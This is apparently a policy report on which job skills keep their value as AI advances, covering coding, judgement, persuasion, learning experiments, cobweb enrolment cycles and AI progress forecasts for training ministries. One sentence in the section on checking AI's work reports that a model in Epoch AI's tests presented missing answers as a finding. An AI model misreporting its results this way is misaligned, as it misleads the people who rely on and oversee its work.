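Skills such as word processing, copy typing and basic coding meet almost none of the criteria for keeping their value as AI improves. The work usually has a known right answer, so employers can quickly check AI's output. Betai and Chen rated how well AI can do freelance work, and gave word processing 9.2 out of 10 and copy typing 9.0. AI already does small coding tasks for about a dollar each.

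The best counter-evidence is that some routine jobs are becoming more technical. The World Bank found that in middle-income countries, demand for advanced digital skills grew fastest in vacancies for sales workers, customer service clerks and clerks who record figures and stock. Employers may want fewer clerks but expect more of each, as happened in accounting. This would help clerks who can already handle data, but not people whose courses taught only the old job.

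Programmers could end up like either kind of clerk. If AI writes the ordinary code and people design the system, fewer people will qualify and they will earn more. If AI also takes over the design and people only describe what they want, many more could do the job, for less money. US payroll data look closer to the first case, with more older developers and fewer young ones, although pay has hardly changed.

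This judgement would be wrong if cheap software created so much extra demand that firms needed large numbers of beginners to supervise it. Hiring of juniors would then recover while AI kept improving, which hasn't happened so far.

### Advanced engineering and checking AI's work

Someone has to decide what a system should do, notice when AI has misunderstood, and take responsibility for the result. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, staff had to notice that GPT-6 Astra had presented missing answers as a finding.

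Checking AI's work is quicker than doing the work, so it may employ few people. If a developer who used to write one feature a day can check one in half an hour, the same output needs one-sixteenth as many developers. Customers would have to order 16 times as much software to keep all the original developers busy. In practice the saving is smaller, because developers also have to plan, test and fix things. Even so, a firm can value a skill highly and need only a few people who have it.

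Checking is also a task that AI can learn. Software already tests whether a program runs, and AI models can review one another's code. Human checking would quickly lose value if firms began to release important software that no person had read and failures didn't become more common.

A course in advanced engineering is therefore more likely to stay useful than one in basic coding, but it's much harder to teach in six months. That also assumes people can still learn engineering, which the experiments later in this section put in doubt.

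### Knowledge of a field and judgement

Judgement means choosing what is worth doing and recognising a poor result, even when nobody has written down the rule. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates it from skill in carrying out a task. The paper assumes rather than shows that thinking tools replace the skill of carrying out tasks. In its model, only some of these tools make judgement more valuable, which is a useful warning against expecting every new tool to do so.

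Most of the evidence suggests that people who already know a field fare better. As the last section described, experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on practice, and the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs followed AI advice that didn't suit their business. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Autor and co-authors (2026), senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better work afterwards without it, while junior ones did not.

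Evidence from poorer countries is thin. *Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026), based on a survey of 105,517 Colombian workers, reports that skills AI can assist earn more where firms have adopted more AI, but only in formal jobs. However, the study has no data on whether firms use AI, and infers adoption from a sector's average income and education and its shares of formal jobs and large firms. The result may show only that richer, more formal sectors pay knowledge workers more.

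A six-month course can't supply ten years of practice, so the finding supports teaching digital and AI skills to nurses, bookkeepers or farm advisers, who already have that practice, rather than retraining them all as junior programmers. This case would weaken if AI began to meet an experienced professional's standard on whole pieces of work, which no model has yet done in Epoch's tests.

Hospitals, law firms and other employers will also affect which knowledge is valuable through how they divide work into jobs. Gans gives the example of a radiologist after AI starts reading scans. A hospital could combine talking to doctors and monitoring the AI in one job, or give each task to a specialist. Knowing how to monitor an AI system would help the radiologist if the hospital combined the tasks, but not if it separated them.

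### Dealing with people

Many lists of safe skills include communication and persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people persuade, using almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat in which an AI model or a person tried to persuade them. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes.

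The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved opinions a further 4.6 points. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI for two four-hour sessions, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a children's charity.

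AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. So the result applies most clearly to written sales, fundraising and customer chat, where a client has no reason to impose those limits.

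Hackenburg and colleagues did not test conversations in person, relationships that last for years, or cases where someone has to answer for the advice. Care work, teaching and management depend on all of these. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes an experiment with 193 teachers in Turkey which suggests that replacing a teacher's own effort with AI can do harm. Sungu, one of the researchers behind the resulting draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, thinks the teachers used AI to produce materials with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffered.

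AI can also make skill with people less scarce by teaching it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication with feedback from an AI coach. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, enough to lift an average person above five-sixths of an untrained group. This suggests a cheap way for training programmes to teach the skill, but employers pay a smaller premium for skills that many people have.

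Confidence in these skills should therefore depend on the setting. The case for face-to-face work would weaken if patients, pupils and customers became as happy with AI that speaks and appears on video as with a person.

### Using AI tools

Governments are most eager to teach AI skills, and employers seem to reward them. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) cites two studies, by Bone and co-authors and by Stephany and Teutloff, which found that workers who list AI skills earn substantially more than similar workers who don't. Bone and co-authors estimated a wage premium of 23 percent from British job adverts.

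Such figures show what employers offer for jobs that mention AI skills, not what a person would gain by learning them. Firms that ask for these skills may be richer, more technical or looking for more senior staff, and researchers can adjust for these differences only as far as the adverts reveal them. Adverts also give little information about jobs that firms fill in other ways. The World Bank notes that online vacancies are skewed towards big cities and office work, particularly in developing countries.

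There are also few of these jobs. Between 2021 and 2024, about 1.5 percent of online vacancies worldwide listed AI skills, which the World Bank defines as building or customising AI models. Vacancies listing generative AI skills rose ninefold over the same period but still made up only one in 500 in 2024. A course on writing better prompts doesn't prepare people for most of the jobs that pay the premium.

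*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* reports an experiment in which recruiters said whom they would interview from generated CVs that differed in whether the candidate had AI skills and who had certified them. Candidates with AI skills were substantially more likely to be invited, though the effect varied by occupation. Software engineers with an online certificate did best, with an interview probability of up to 72 percent. This is better evidence than adverts that listing AI skills itself helps, but the experiment didn't test whether it leads to a job or a higher salary. Listing AI skills also helps partly because other applicants lack them, and the UK alone wants to give AI skills to 10 million workers.

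MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* explains why early premiums can be large but short-lived. New kinds of work pay more because few people have the required expertise. The premium lasts only while that expertise is hard to acquire, and AI companies are working to make their products easy to use.

Advice on prompting has become outdated quickly. In 2022, adding "let's think step by step" to a question made language models noticeably better at arithmetic and logic, and prompting guides soon recommended it. Newer models work through a problem before answering without being told to. In Betai and Chen's ratings, "ChatGPT usage" scored 9.0 for how well AI could do it. On the freelance platform they studied, demand for AI-related work rose but pay did not.

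Fitting AI into a firm's work is harder to automate than writing prompts. It requires knowing which records the firm keeps, where errors are expensive and which staff will have to change what they do. Much of this knowledge is about the firm, so it should stay useful longer than knowledge of any one tool. If AI products remained awkward to use for years, simpler skills such as writing prompts would also keep more of their value.

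### Work that needs physical presence

A chatbot can't lift a patient or solder a joint. Betai and Chen rated soldering 2.9 and asbestos removal 2.5. The number of young home health aides on American payrolls has been growing.

In Colombia, the jobs that language models affect least are mostly the ones that robots could affect most. Espinal Maya's ratings of how much AI can assist each occupation have a correlation of −0.89 with an existing measure of exposure to robots. Cheap robots that could work in ordinary homes and on building sites would put more physical jobs at risk, and office workers who lose their jobs may compete for physical ones before then.

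Physical work doesn't always pay well either. The inventory clerks kept their jobs because somebody still had to move the stock, but their pay fell. Prospects are better in trades that require both physical presence and expertise that takes years to learn, such as nursing or electrical work. A digital skills programme could help workers in those trades, for example by teaching electricians to use diagnostic software, but it can't replace training in the trade itself.

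### Foundational skills

Reading, writing, mathematics and the ability to learn make it easier to pick up whatever skills employers want next. The World Bank describes critical thinking, problem-solving and adaptability as durable, and says specialised technical skills are vulnerable to going out of date. It adds that graduates with weak foundational skills often struggle to adapt, even when they have technical expertise.

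The argument is persuasive, but nobody has followed people through the current wave of AI for long enough to test it. There is some evidence against it in the American study of schooling described earlier, which found that the return to an extra year of education fell slightly in the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. But that return reflects both foundational skills and the specialised knowledge people acquire in their later years of education, so the finding doesn't settle the matter.

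*Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that AI makes foundational skills more important. In its model, students can work on a task, which builds skill, or hand it to AI, which doesn't. They choose by comparing what they could produce themselves with what AI would produce for them. Students with strong skills have less reason to hand the work over, and they use better AI to get more from their own effort. Weaker students are more tempted to let AI do everything, so each improvement in AI makes them learn more slowly.

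If Davies is right, it would be a mistake to skip the foundations just because AI can write and calculate. Evidence that people with weak reading and mathematics learn new jobs with AI as fast as anyone else would count strongly against this view.

### Can people still learn to check AI?

People have usually learned to spot bad work by doing the work themselves. If beginners hand that work to AI instead, fewer people may be able to check it later. Several experiments have tested whether this happens.

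*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with different kinds of help. One group used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used a tutor version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and similar resources. During practice, grades were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than in the third group. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. The tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm, but its advantage during practice did not carry over to work without AI.

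In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on people who already programmed. They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The assisted group did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging, the skill a person most needs to check AI's code.

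How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference to their quiz scores. Those who let it write or repair their code averaged under 40 percent. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65 percent or more. But each pattern covers only two to seven people, and they chose it themselves, so the better learners may have asked better questions. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so we can't tell from the study how much they would have remembered a month later. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

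Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, just short of statistical significance. Rule-breaking by some students on the first test might explain up to about a fifth of the first gain. Across 14 other experiments, the average effect of AI on learning was also positive, at 0.19 standard deviations.

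The instructions may explain much of the difference. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes fixed the study time and paid students partly for what they had learned. Under those conditions, most students used AI to explain things. The few who had it write the essay handed in much better work at first, but had lost the advantage a week later. A junior employee with a deadline is more like Shen and Tamkin's developers, so AI may harm learning more at work than in a classroom.

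In ordinary courses, students can get higher marks with AI help without learning more. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026), students who got early access to AI help in a course on mathematical proof scored 2.6 points higher on homework but no higher on an exam taken without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students on a commercial learning platform spent less time on mathematics problems after ChatGPT's release and learned less. That study did not randomly assign students, but it covers millions of answers over almost three years.

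AI tools built for teaching do better. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and found that the two tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that personalising an AI tutor raised exam scores by a further 0.145 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about six in 100 classmates.

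All this evidence covers hours or months of learning, not careers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such experiments don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Most of the experiments used chatbots that respond only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer tools that write whole programs unprompted, because users have even less to think about. People can still learn to check AI's work, but they need time set aside for it and some work that they do themselves.

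### How much confidence each skill deserves

The table gives a rough chance, judged from the evidence above, that each skill will still earn at least half of today's extra pay in five years. That requires the extra pay to erode by less than about 13 percent a year. A skill can meet this threshold and still not earn back the cost of a course, since the $1,400 programme in the earlier example needed an erosion rate below 7.9 percent.

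| Skill | Confidence that it keeps its value | What would change this most |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coding, data entry, scripted support | Very low, about 1 in 10 | Hiring of beginners recovers while AI keeps improving |
| Everyday use of AI tools | Very low, about 1 in 10 | AI products stay hard to use |
| Persuading or advising strangers in writing | Low, about 1 in 5 | Customers or laws insist on a person |
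| Fitting AI into a firm's work | Moderate, about 2 in 5 | AI learns how a firm works without much help |
| Advanced engineering and checking AI's work | Moderate, about 1 in 2 | Firms safely release software that no person has checked |
| Knowledge of a field plus judgement | Fairly high, about 3 in 5 | AI meets professional standards on whole pieces of work |
| Dealing with people face to face | Fairly high, about 2 in 3 | People become equally happy with AI that speaks and appears on video |
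| Skilled work that needs physical presence | High, about 3 in 4 | Cheap robots work well in homes and on building sites |
| Foundational skills | High, about 3 in 4 | People without them learn new jobs just as fast with AI |

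## Why planners may choose the wrong skills

A ministry that accepted those odds could still fund the wrong courses. Officials usually decide what to teach by looking at current vacancies and wages. Someone then has to write the syllabus and find teachers, so trainees may not look for work until years later. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a proposal for updating computing courses, argues that AI is shifting computing work towards checking and supervising automated systems faster than many curricula have changed.

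The choice is also hard to undo. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how American colleges put up buildings and hired specialist staff for a subject that students have since begun to leave. Neumont University in Salt Lake City renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and changed its name back in 2025.

### The cobweb: everyone follows the same wage

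Freeman (1976) explained in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* why a market for graduates can swing between shortage and glut. Students choose engineering when engineers' pay is high, but they graduate together four or five years later and push pay down, so the next students stay away. On a graph of pay against the number of graduates, this cycle spirals inwards like a cobweb.

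Suppose American employers hire 100 new engineers a year at $60,000, and a space programme makes them want 130 at that salary. Each extra $1,000 in salary attracts one more engineering student and makes employers hire two fewer engineers. Colleges can't produce more graduates for four years, so employers outbid one another until the salary reaches $75,000. That salary attracts 115 students, but when they graduate, employers will hire them all only at $67,500. The lower salary attracts about 108 students, who earn about $71,000 when they graduate. The market eventually settles at 110 graduates a year and $70,000. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the same sequence, with complaints of "shortages" turning into talk of a "glut" about four years later.

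The cycle fits the history of American engineering fairly well. *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) re-estimated Freeman's equations and extended them to 1986. First-year engineering enrolment rose from about 30,000 to 80,000 in the 1950s, dipped, recovered by the mid-1960s, slumped in the early 1970s and then climbed to a peak in 1982. The number of 18-year-old men grew through most of this period, so population can't explain the swings. Enrolment moved much more closely with research spending and with engineers' pay relative to other graduates'.

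Students may be less short-sighted than Freeman assumed. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand also fits the data reasonably well. Such students would cause smaller swings. Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments shouldn't subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than students and employers do. A ministry that gets its information from the same employers would find that condition hard to meet.

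Shorter training should also make the swings smaller. The National Academy of Engineering notes that skilled-worker visas have had this effect since 1990, because employers can bring in engineers within about a year instead of waiting for new graduates. A six-month bootcamp likewise supplies workers sooner than a degree does. AI can supply some skills immediately, so a shortage that would once have kept wages high for four years may end before even a bootcamp's students finish.

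### Peterson's model: easier to teach, worth less

The cobweb arises because students don't account for each other's choices. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) describes a different mistake, which a planner could make even if nobody else reacted. AI can make a skill easier to teach and also reduce what employers pay for it, and the planner may notice only the first effect.

In the model, a planner divides a fixed teaching time T between two skills. Skill A might be routine coding and skill B negotiation. Students spend t_A hours on A and the remaining T − t_A on B, and K stands for how advanced AI is. The functions f_A and f_B give how much of each skill students learn. A "naive" planner chooses t_A to maximise

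p_A × f_A(t_A, K) + p_B × f_B(T − t_A, K)

where p_A and p_B are what the skills paid at the start. An "informed" planner maximises

w_A(K) × f_A(t_A, K) + w_B(K) × f_B(T − t_A, K)

where w_A(K) and w_B(K) are what the skills will pay once AI has reached level K. Both planners know how well AI teaches, but only the informed one allows for its effect on wages.

Peterson gives no numerical example, so the table below uses invented numbers. There are 100 hours of teaching, and the amount learned grows with the square root of the hours, so each extra hour adds less than the last. With AI, people learn more of skill A per hour of teaching, but the skill pays less, and nothing changes for skill B.

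| Illustrative case | Before AI | Some AI | More AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of teaching A | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Pay per unit of A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hours on A, naive planner | 50 | 69 | 80 |
| Hours on A, informed planner | 50 | 36 | 26 |
| Trainees' pay, naive planner | 100 | 83 | 70 |
| Trainees' pay, informed planner | 100 | 88 | 82 |

In this example, shifting hours to follow the teaching gains does far more harm than leaving the timetable unchanged. In the middle column, the naive planner's students learn about three-quarters more of skill A than before. Their pay would have risen by 27 percent at the old wages, but instead it falls by 17 percent. If the planner had kept the timetable at 50 hours for each skill, students' pay would have been only 1 percent lower than under the informed planner in the middle column and 3 percent lower in the last.

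The result that the gap keeps growing depends on the assumption that the fall in A's pay outweighs the gain in teaching it. When AI makes teaching A 50 percent more productive, A's pay has to fall by more than a third before the informed planner moves time away from it. If the pay fell by only 20 percent, the informed planner would also teach more of A, 59 hours instead of 50. The naive planner would still spend too much time on A, but the excess would be 10 hours rather than 33. Peterson assumes that the wage effect is larger but doesn't estimate either effect.

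In the model, wages also don't depend on how many people learn each skill. If every ministry read Peterson and switched to skill B, they could create a glut of B and start their own cobweb cycle of surpluses and shortages.

### Twenty teachers and six AI models

Peterson surveyed a convenience sample of 20 educators to study whether the skills that AI helps most to teach are also the ones it disrupts most at work. Each educator rated how much AI would improve the teaching of eight randomly chosen skills. Their answers covered 90 of the 194 skills on Peterson's list, with an average of fewer than two ratings per covered skill.

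Peterson also ranked the same skills by disruption at work. Six AI models compared the skills in pairs, and Peterson combined the results with the Elo system used to rank chess players. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.377. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 69 percent of pairs, the skill that educators think AI teaches better is also the more disrupted one.

The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it only weakly supports the model. Educators gave opinions about teaching, not measured results. More seriously, Peterson instructed the AI models to count cases where AI helps workers as well as cases where it replaces them, so a skill that AI makes more valuable could rank as highly disrupted. The model needs a forecast of falling pay, but the index is closer to the exposure scores described earlier.

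The survey is more useful for suggesting why the two effects might go together. Peterson separated "closed" skills, which follow a procedure and have checkable answers, from "open" skills, which depend on context. Closed skills scored higher on both lists. When Peterson allowed for this difference, the link between the two lists weakened by nearly 40 percent but remained.

### When the middle level pays least

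Peterson's second version of the model divides skill A into three levels, with a fixed payment for each. People with basic knowledge earn something because it helps them work with AI, and experts earn the most. People in the middle earn no more than those with basic knowledge, and possibly less, because AI does what they can do.

Suppose a student divides 100 hours between coding and another skill. Basic coding takes no hours and adds $10,000 a year to the student's pay, middling coding takes 30 hours and adds $8,000, and expert coding takes 60 hours and adds $30,000. The other skill adds $30,000 if it gets all 100 hours, about $25,000 for 70 hours and $19,000 for 40. A student who spends no time on coding therefore earns $40,000, one who stops at the middle level earns about $33,000, and one who becomes an expert earns $49,000. A planner who expects each extra hour of coding to raise pay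 a little could easily stop at 30 hours.

The best choice can also change suddenly. If expert pay in the example fell from $30,000 to $20,000, the expert would earn $39,000 in total, and the student would do better to skip coding altogether.

Many bootcamps probably aim at this middle level, because six months is enough to learn to write ordinary programs but rarely enough to learn to design large systems. The American payroll figures for developers only partly fit this explanation, because pay has hardly changed.

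Peterson advises teaching everyone digital literacy and preparing a selected group for expertise. The first half doesn't follow from the model, because its students receive the basic payment without any teaching. A government would need separate evidence that basic courses are worth their cost. The second half is risky because the model assumes that the level at which expertise begins stays the same. If AI gets better at system design, a course that was long enough to produce experts when it started may produce only middling programmers by the time it ends.

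### American students are leaving computing

In Peterson's model, students learn whatever the planner chooses, but American undergraduates choose their own subject, and they have turned away from computing, the skill that AI does well. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 percent.

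Computing enrolment had boomed before this. MarketWatch, using the same organisation's data, reports that four-year programmes had 148,886 students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. If the preliminary 12.4 percent fall applies to the 2025 figure, about 181,000 students remain, roughly 22 percent below the 2024 peak but still about a fifth more than in 2018.

The timing looks like a cobweb cycle. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, report that advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, yet enrolment was still very high two years later. They put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1 percent and attribute it partly to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom. But according to MarketWatch, many high-school students concluded that AI would eventually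 do much of the coding, a forecast that Peterson's naive planner fails to make.

Where officials set the timetable, they have often moved towards computing. Eight American states require computer science for graduation, and Britain has brought forward its TechFirst target by a year. Peterson predicts this shift, but nothing suggests that either policy came about because AI had made computing easier to teach.

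### Correction or new overshoot?

Students who started college in 2026 will mostly graduate in 2030, so the cobweb model would predict a shortage of programmers around then. Neumont's chief executive, Aaron Reed, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create one. Reed has an interest in this argument because Neumont sells computing degrees, but there is a precedent for it. Engineering enrolment slumped in the early 1970s, when people worried about a surplus of engineers, and then grew for almost a decade.

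The supply of new computer science graduates will probably shrink further even if students stop leaving the subject. Total enrolment includes several years' intake, so it falls more slowly than the number of new students. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch. Graduate numbers are already falling at Stanford, which awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than the year before, a drop of almost 14 percent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford*).

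So far the fall in enrolment looks more like a correction than an overshoot. It is about 22 percent below its peak, and the payroll data imply that American firms hire roughly a fifth fewer beginners in exposed jobs than they otherwise would. The peak was probably too high, given the unemployment among recent graduates. But two more falls of 12.4 percent would leave about 139,000 students, fewer than in 2018. That would make sense only if employers wanted fewer new programmers in the early 2030s than they did before the boom.

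The two models imply opposite responses to the same slump. If the market is in a cobweb cycle, a government should keep computing places open while students stay away, because the next graduates will be scarce. If AI has permanently reduced demand for beginners, the government should let those places close. Starting pay and hiring over the next few years will help show which is happening. In a cobweb cycle, both improve as fewer people graduate. If they keep getting worse while the number of graduates falls, the cause is weaker demand.

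### Why ministries like certificates

Even an official who understood all this might choose skill A. Peterson points out that schools and planners are often accountable for short-term, measurable results such as test scores, which makes teaching A a rational choice. Peterson therefore blames the institutions rather than the planners' judgement.

A minister can announce the number of certificates within a year, but a fair comparison of trainees' earnings takes several years and may come out after the minister has left office. India could report 47.8 million digital literacy certificates without knowing how many holders had found better jobs. Issuing more certificates also benefits training providers that are paid per certificate and companies whose products the course teaches.

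Certificates also favour skills that are easier to automate. A cheap test needs questions with clear right answers, so a programme that must certify thousands of people will tend to teach closed skills. Peterson notes that developers can train AI particularly well on tasks with clear right answers, because software can check each attempt automatically.

The pressure is worse for qualities that no exam measures well, such as persistence. In a third version of the model, even a planner who forecast wages perfectly would neglect these qualities unless someone counted them as a goal. Schools would also buy too much AI teaching software, because they would notice the higher scores but not the loss of persistence. Peterson assumes that such software harms persistence, but the effect probably depends on the software's design, as the harm to learning did in the Turkish mathematics experiment.

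Certificates are still useful because a ministry that pays providers needs some proof that they taught anything. But if the ministry also funds subjects according to how many certificates they produce, it will favour a course in spreadsheet formulas over one in dealing with angry customers, whatever employers need.

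## Choosing what to fund when the speed of AI progress is unknown

Even a planner who does not care about certificates has to guess how good AI will be when trainees look for work. Serious forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability differ by more than a decade.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out how long a task has to be before an AI model fails at it half the time. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

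If that pace continued, models would manage tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, by autumn 2028. But METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that rate, models would reach the same point in mid-2030.

The trend holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A steady doubling time can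 therefore hide changes in how quickly models are really improving.

It is less clear what a time horizon means for jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of a professional's work. METR's test tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people it times don't know the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR expects horizons for other valuable work to vary enormously. These limits matter less for training programmes than for the economy as a whole, because many courses prepare beginners to do clear, self-contained tasks.

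Progress may be slower on work that is hard to check, because developers can't train AI on it as easily. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. In METR's latest tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

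*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger objection, comparing projections of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For the same models, at an 80 percent success rate, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a test.

If even a gap that large stayed the same size, it would only delay progress, by about 18 months for a factor of 33 at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If that continues, beginners' jobs could last years longer than METR's trend suggests. But four months is a short time, and the projections come from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's own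 tests of those models. Anthropic, which publishes less, may also be well ahead of both companies.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040 and beyond

AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. These forecasters all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

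One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's (2026) podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about how likely AI is to improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

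Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but does not think current models can already do all office work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but still expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. A course that prepares people for one specific job is therefore risky even if AI does not suddenly put everyone out of work.

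### School reform takes longer than most of the forecasts

Suppose a ministry decides in 2027 to improve mathematics teaching and needs three years to write the syllabus and train teachers. An 11-year-old who starts the new lessons in 2030 leaves school in 2037 and, after a degree, looks for work in about 2041. Most school reforms take 10 to 15 years to produce their first working graduates. Erdil, the slower of the two forecasters, thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not by the time this pupil starts work.

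METR's trend isn't useful for planning ten years ahead. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow in that time from 27 hours to nearly 300 billion hours, about as much as all American workers do in a year. Long before then, either the trend will have ended or the choice between school subjects will matter much less for pay.

A ministry can get results sooner by starting with older pupils. If teaching for 16-year-olds improves from 2030, employers could benefit by 2032, although pupils who fell behind at seven are often harder to help at 16.

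### Choosing the smallest regret

Regret offers a way to choose without first agreeing on a forecast. It is the gap between what a choice pays in a given future and what the best choice would have paid in that future. The table below uses invented payoffs for three futures:

- **Slow progress:** AI stays unreliable at work that software can't check.
- **Continuing progress:** AI takes over more computer work each year, but people still supply the judgement.
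- **Very fast progress:** AI does almost all computer work within about five years.

Each payoff is the benefit, in today's money, from spending $100, so a programme that pays 100 breaks even. Money in reserve always pays 100 because the government can hand it back to taxpayers. Regret is in brackets.

| Choice (invented figures) | Slow | Continuing | Very fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
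| Narrow job course | 180 (0) | 90 (40) | 20 (80) | 80 |
| Employer-linked training | 150 (30) | 120 (10) | 50 (50) | 50 |
| Foundational schooling | 140 (40) | 130 (0) | 90 (10) | 40 |
| Money held in reserve | 100 (80) | 100 (30) | 100 (0) | 80 |
| Half employer-linked, half schooling | 145 (35) | 125 (5) | 70 (30) | 35 |

The narrow course is the best choice if AI progress is slow but the worst in the other two scenarios. Doing nothing is as risky as the narrow course, because it wastes a good opportunity if progress is slow. Foundational schooling has the smallest regret of any single choice, and splitting the money equally between schooling and employer-linked training lowers it slightly further.

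Putting a quarter of the money into the narrow course and the rest into schooling is better still, and lowers the largest regret to 30. Although the narrow course is the riskiest choice, including some of it helps because it does best under slow progress, where schooling is furthest behind. But this depends on the narrow course's figure of 180, which is generous, since most of the bootcamps described earlier did little for employment even before AI could code. If the figure were only 130, employer-linked training would be the best choice under slow progress, and schooling alone would have a largest regret of just 10.

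That change shows a weakness of the method. Regret depends on the alternatives, so the score for schooling improves from 40 to 10 even though schooling's own results are the same as before. The method also ignores probability, so a future with a 1 percent chance counts as much as one with a 60 percent chance.

A ministry with even a rough idea of the odds can compare average payoffs instead. Using the table's figures, schooling has the highest average payoff as long as the chance of slow progress is at most 50% and the chance of very fast progress is at most 75%. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about 2029, but they could probably both accept a budget on those terms.

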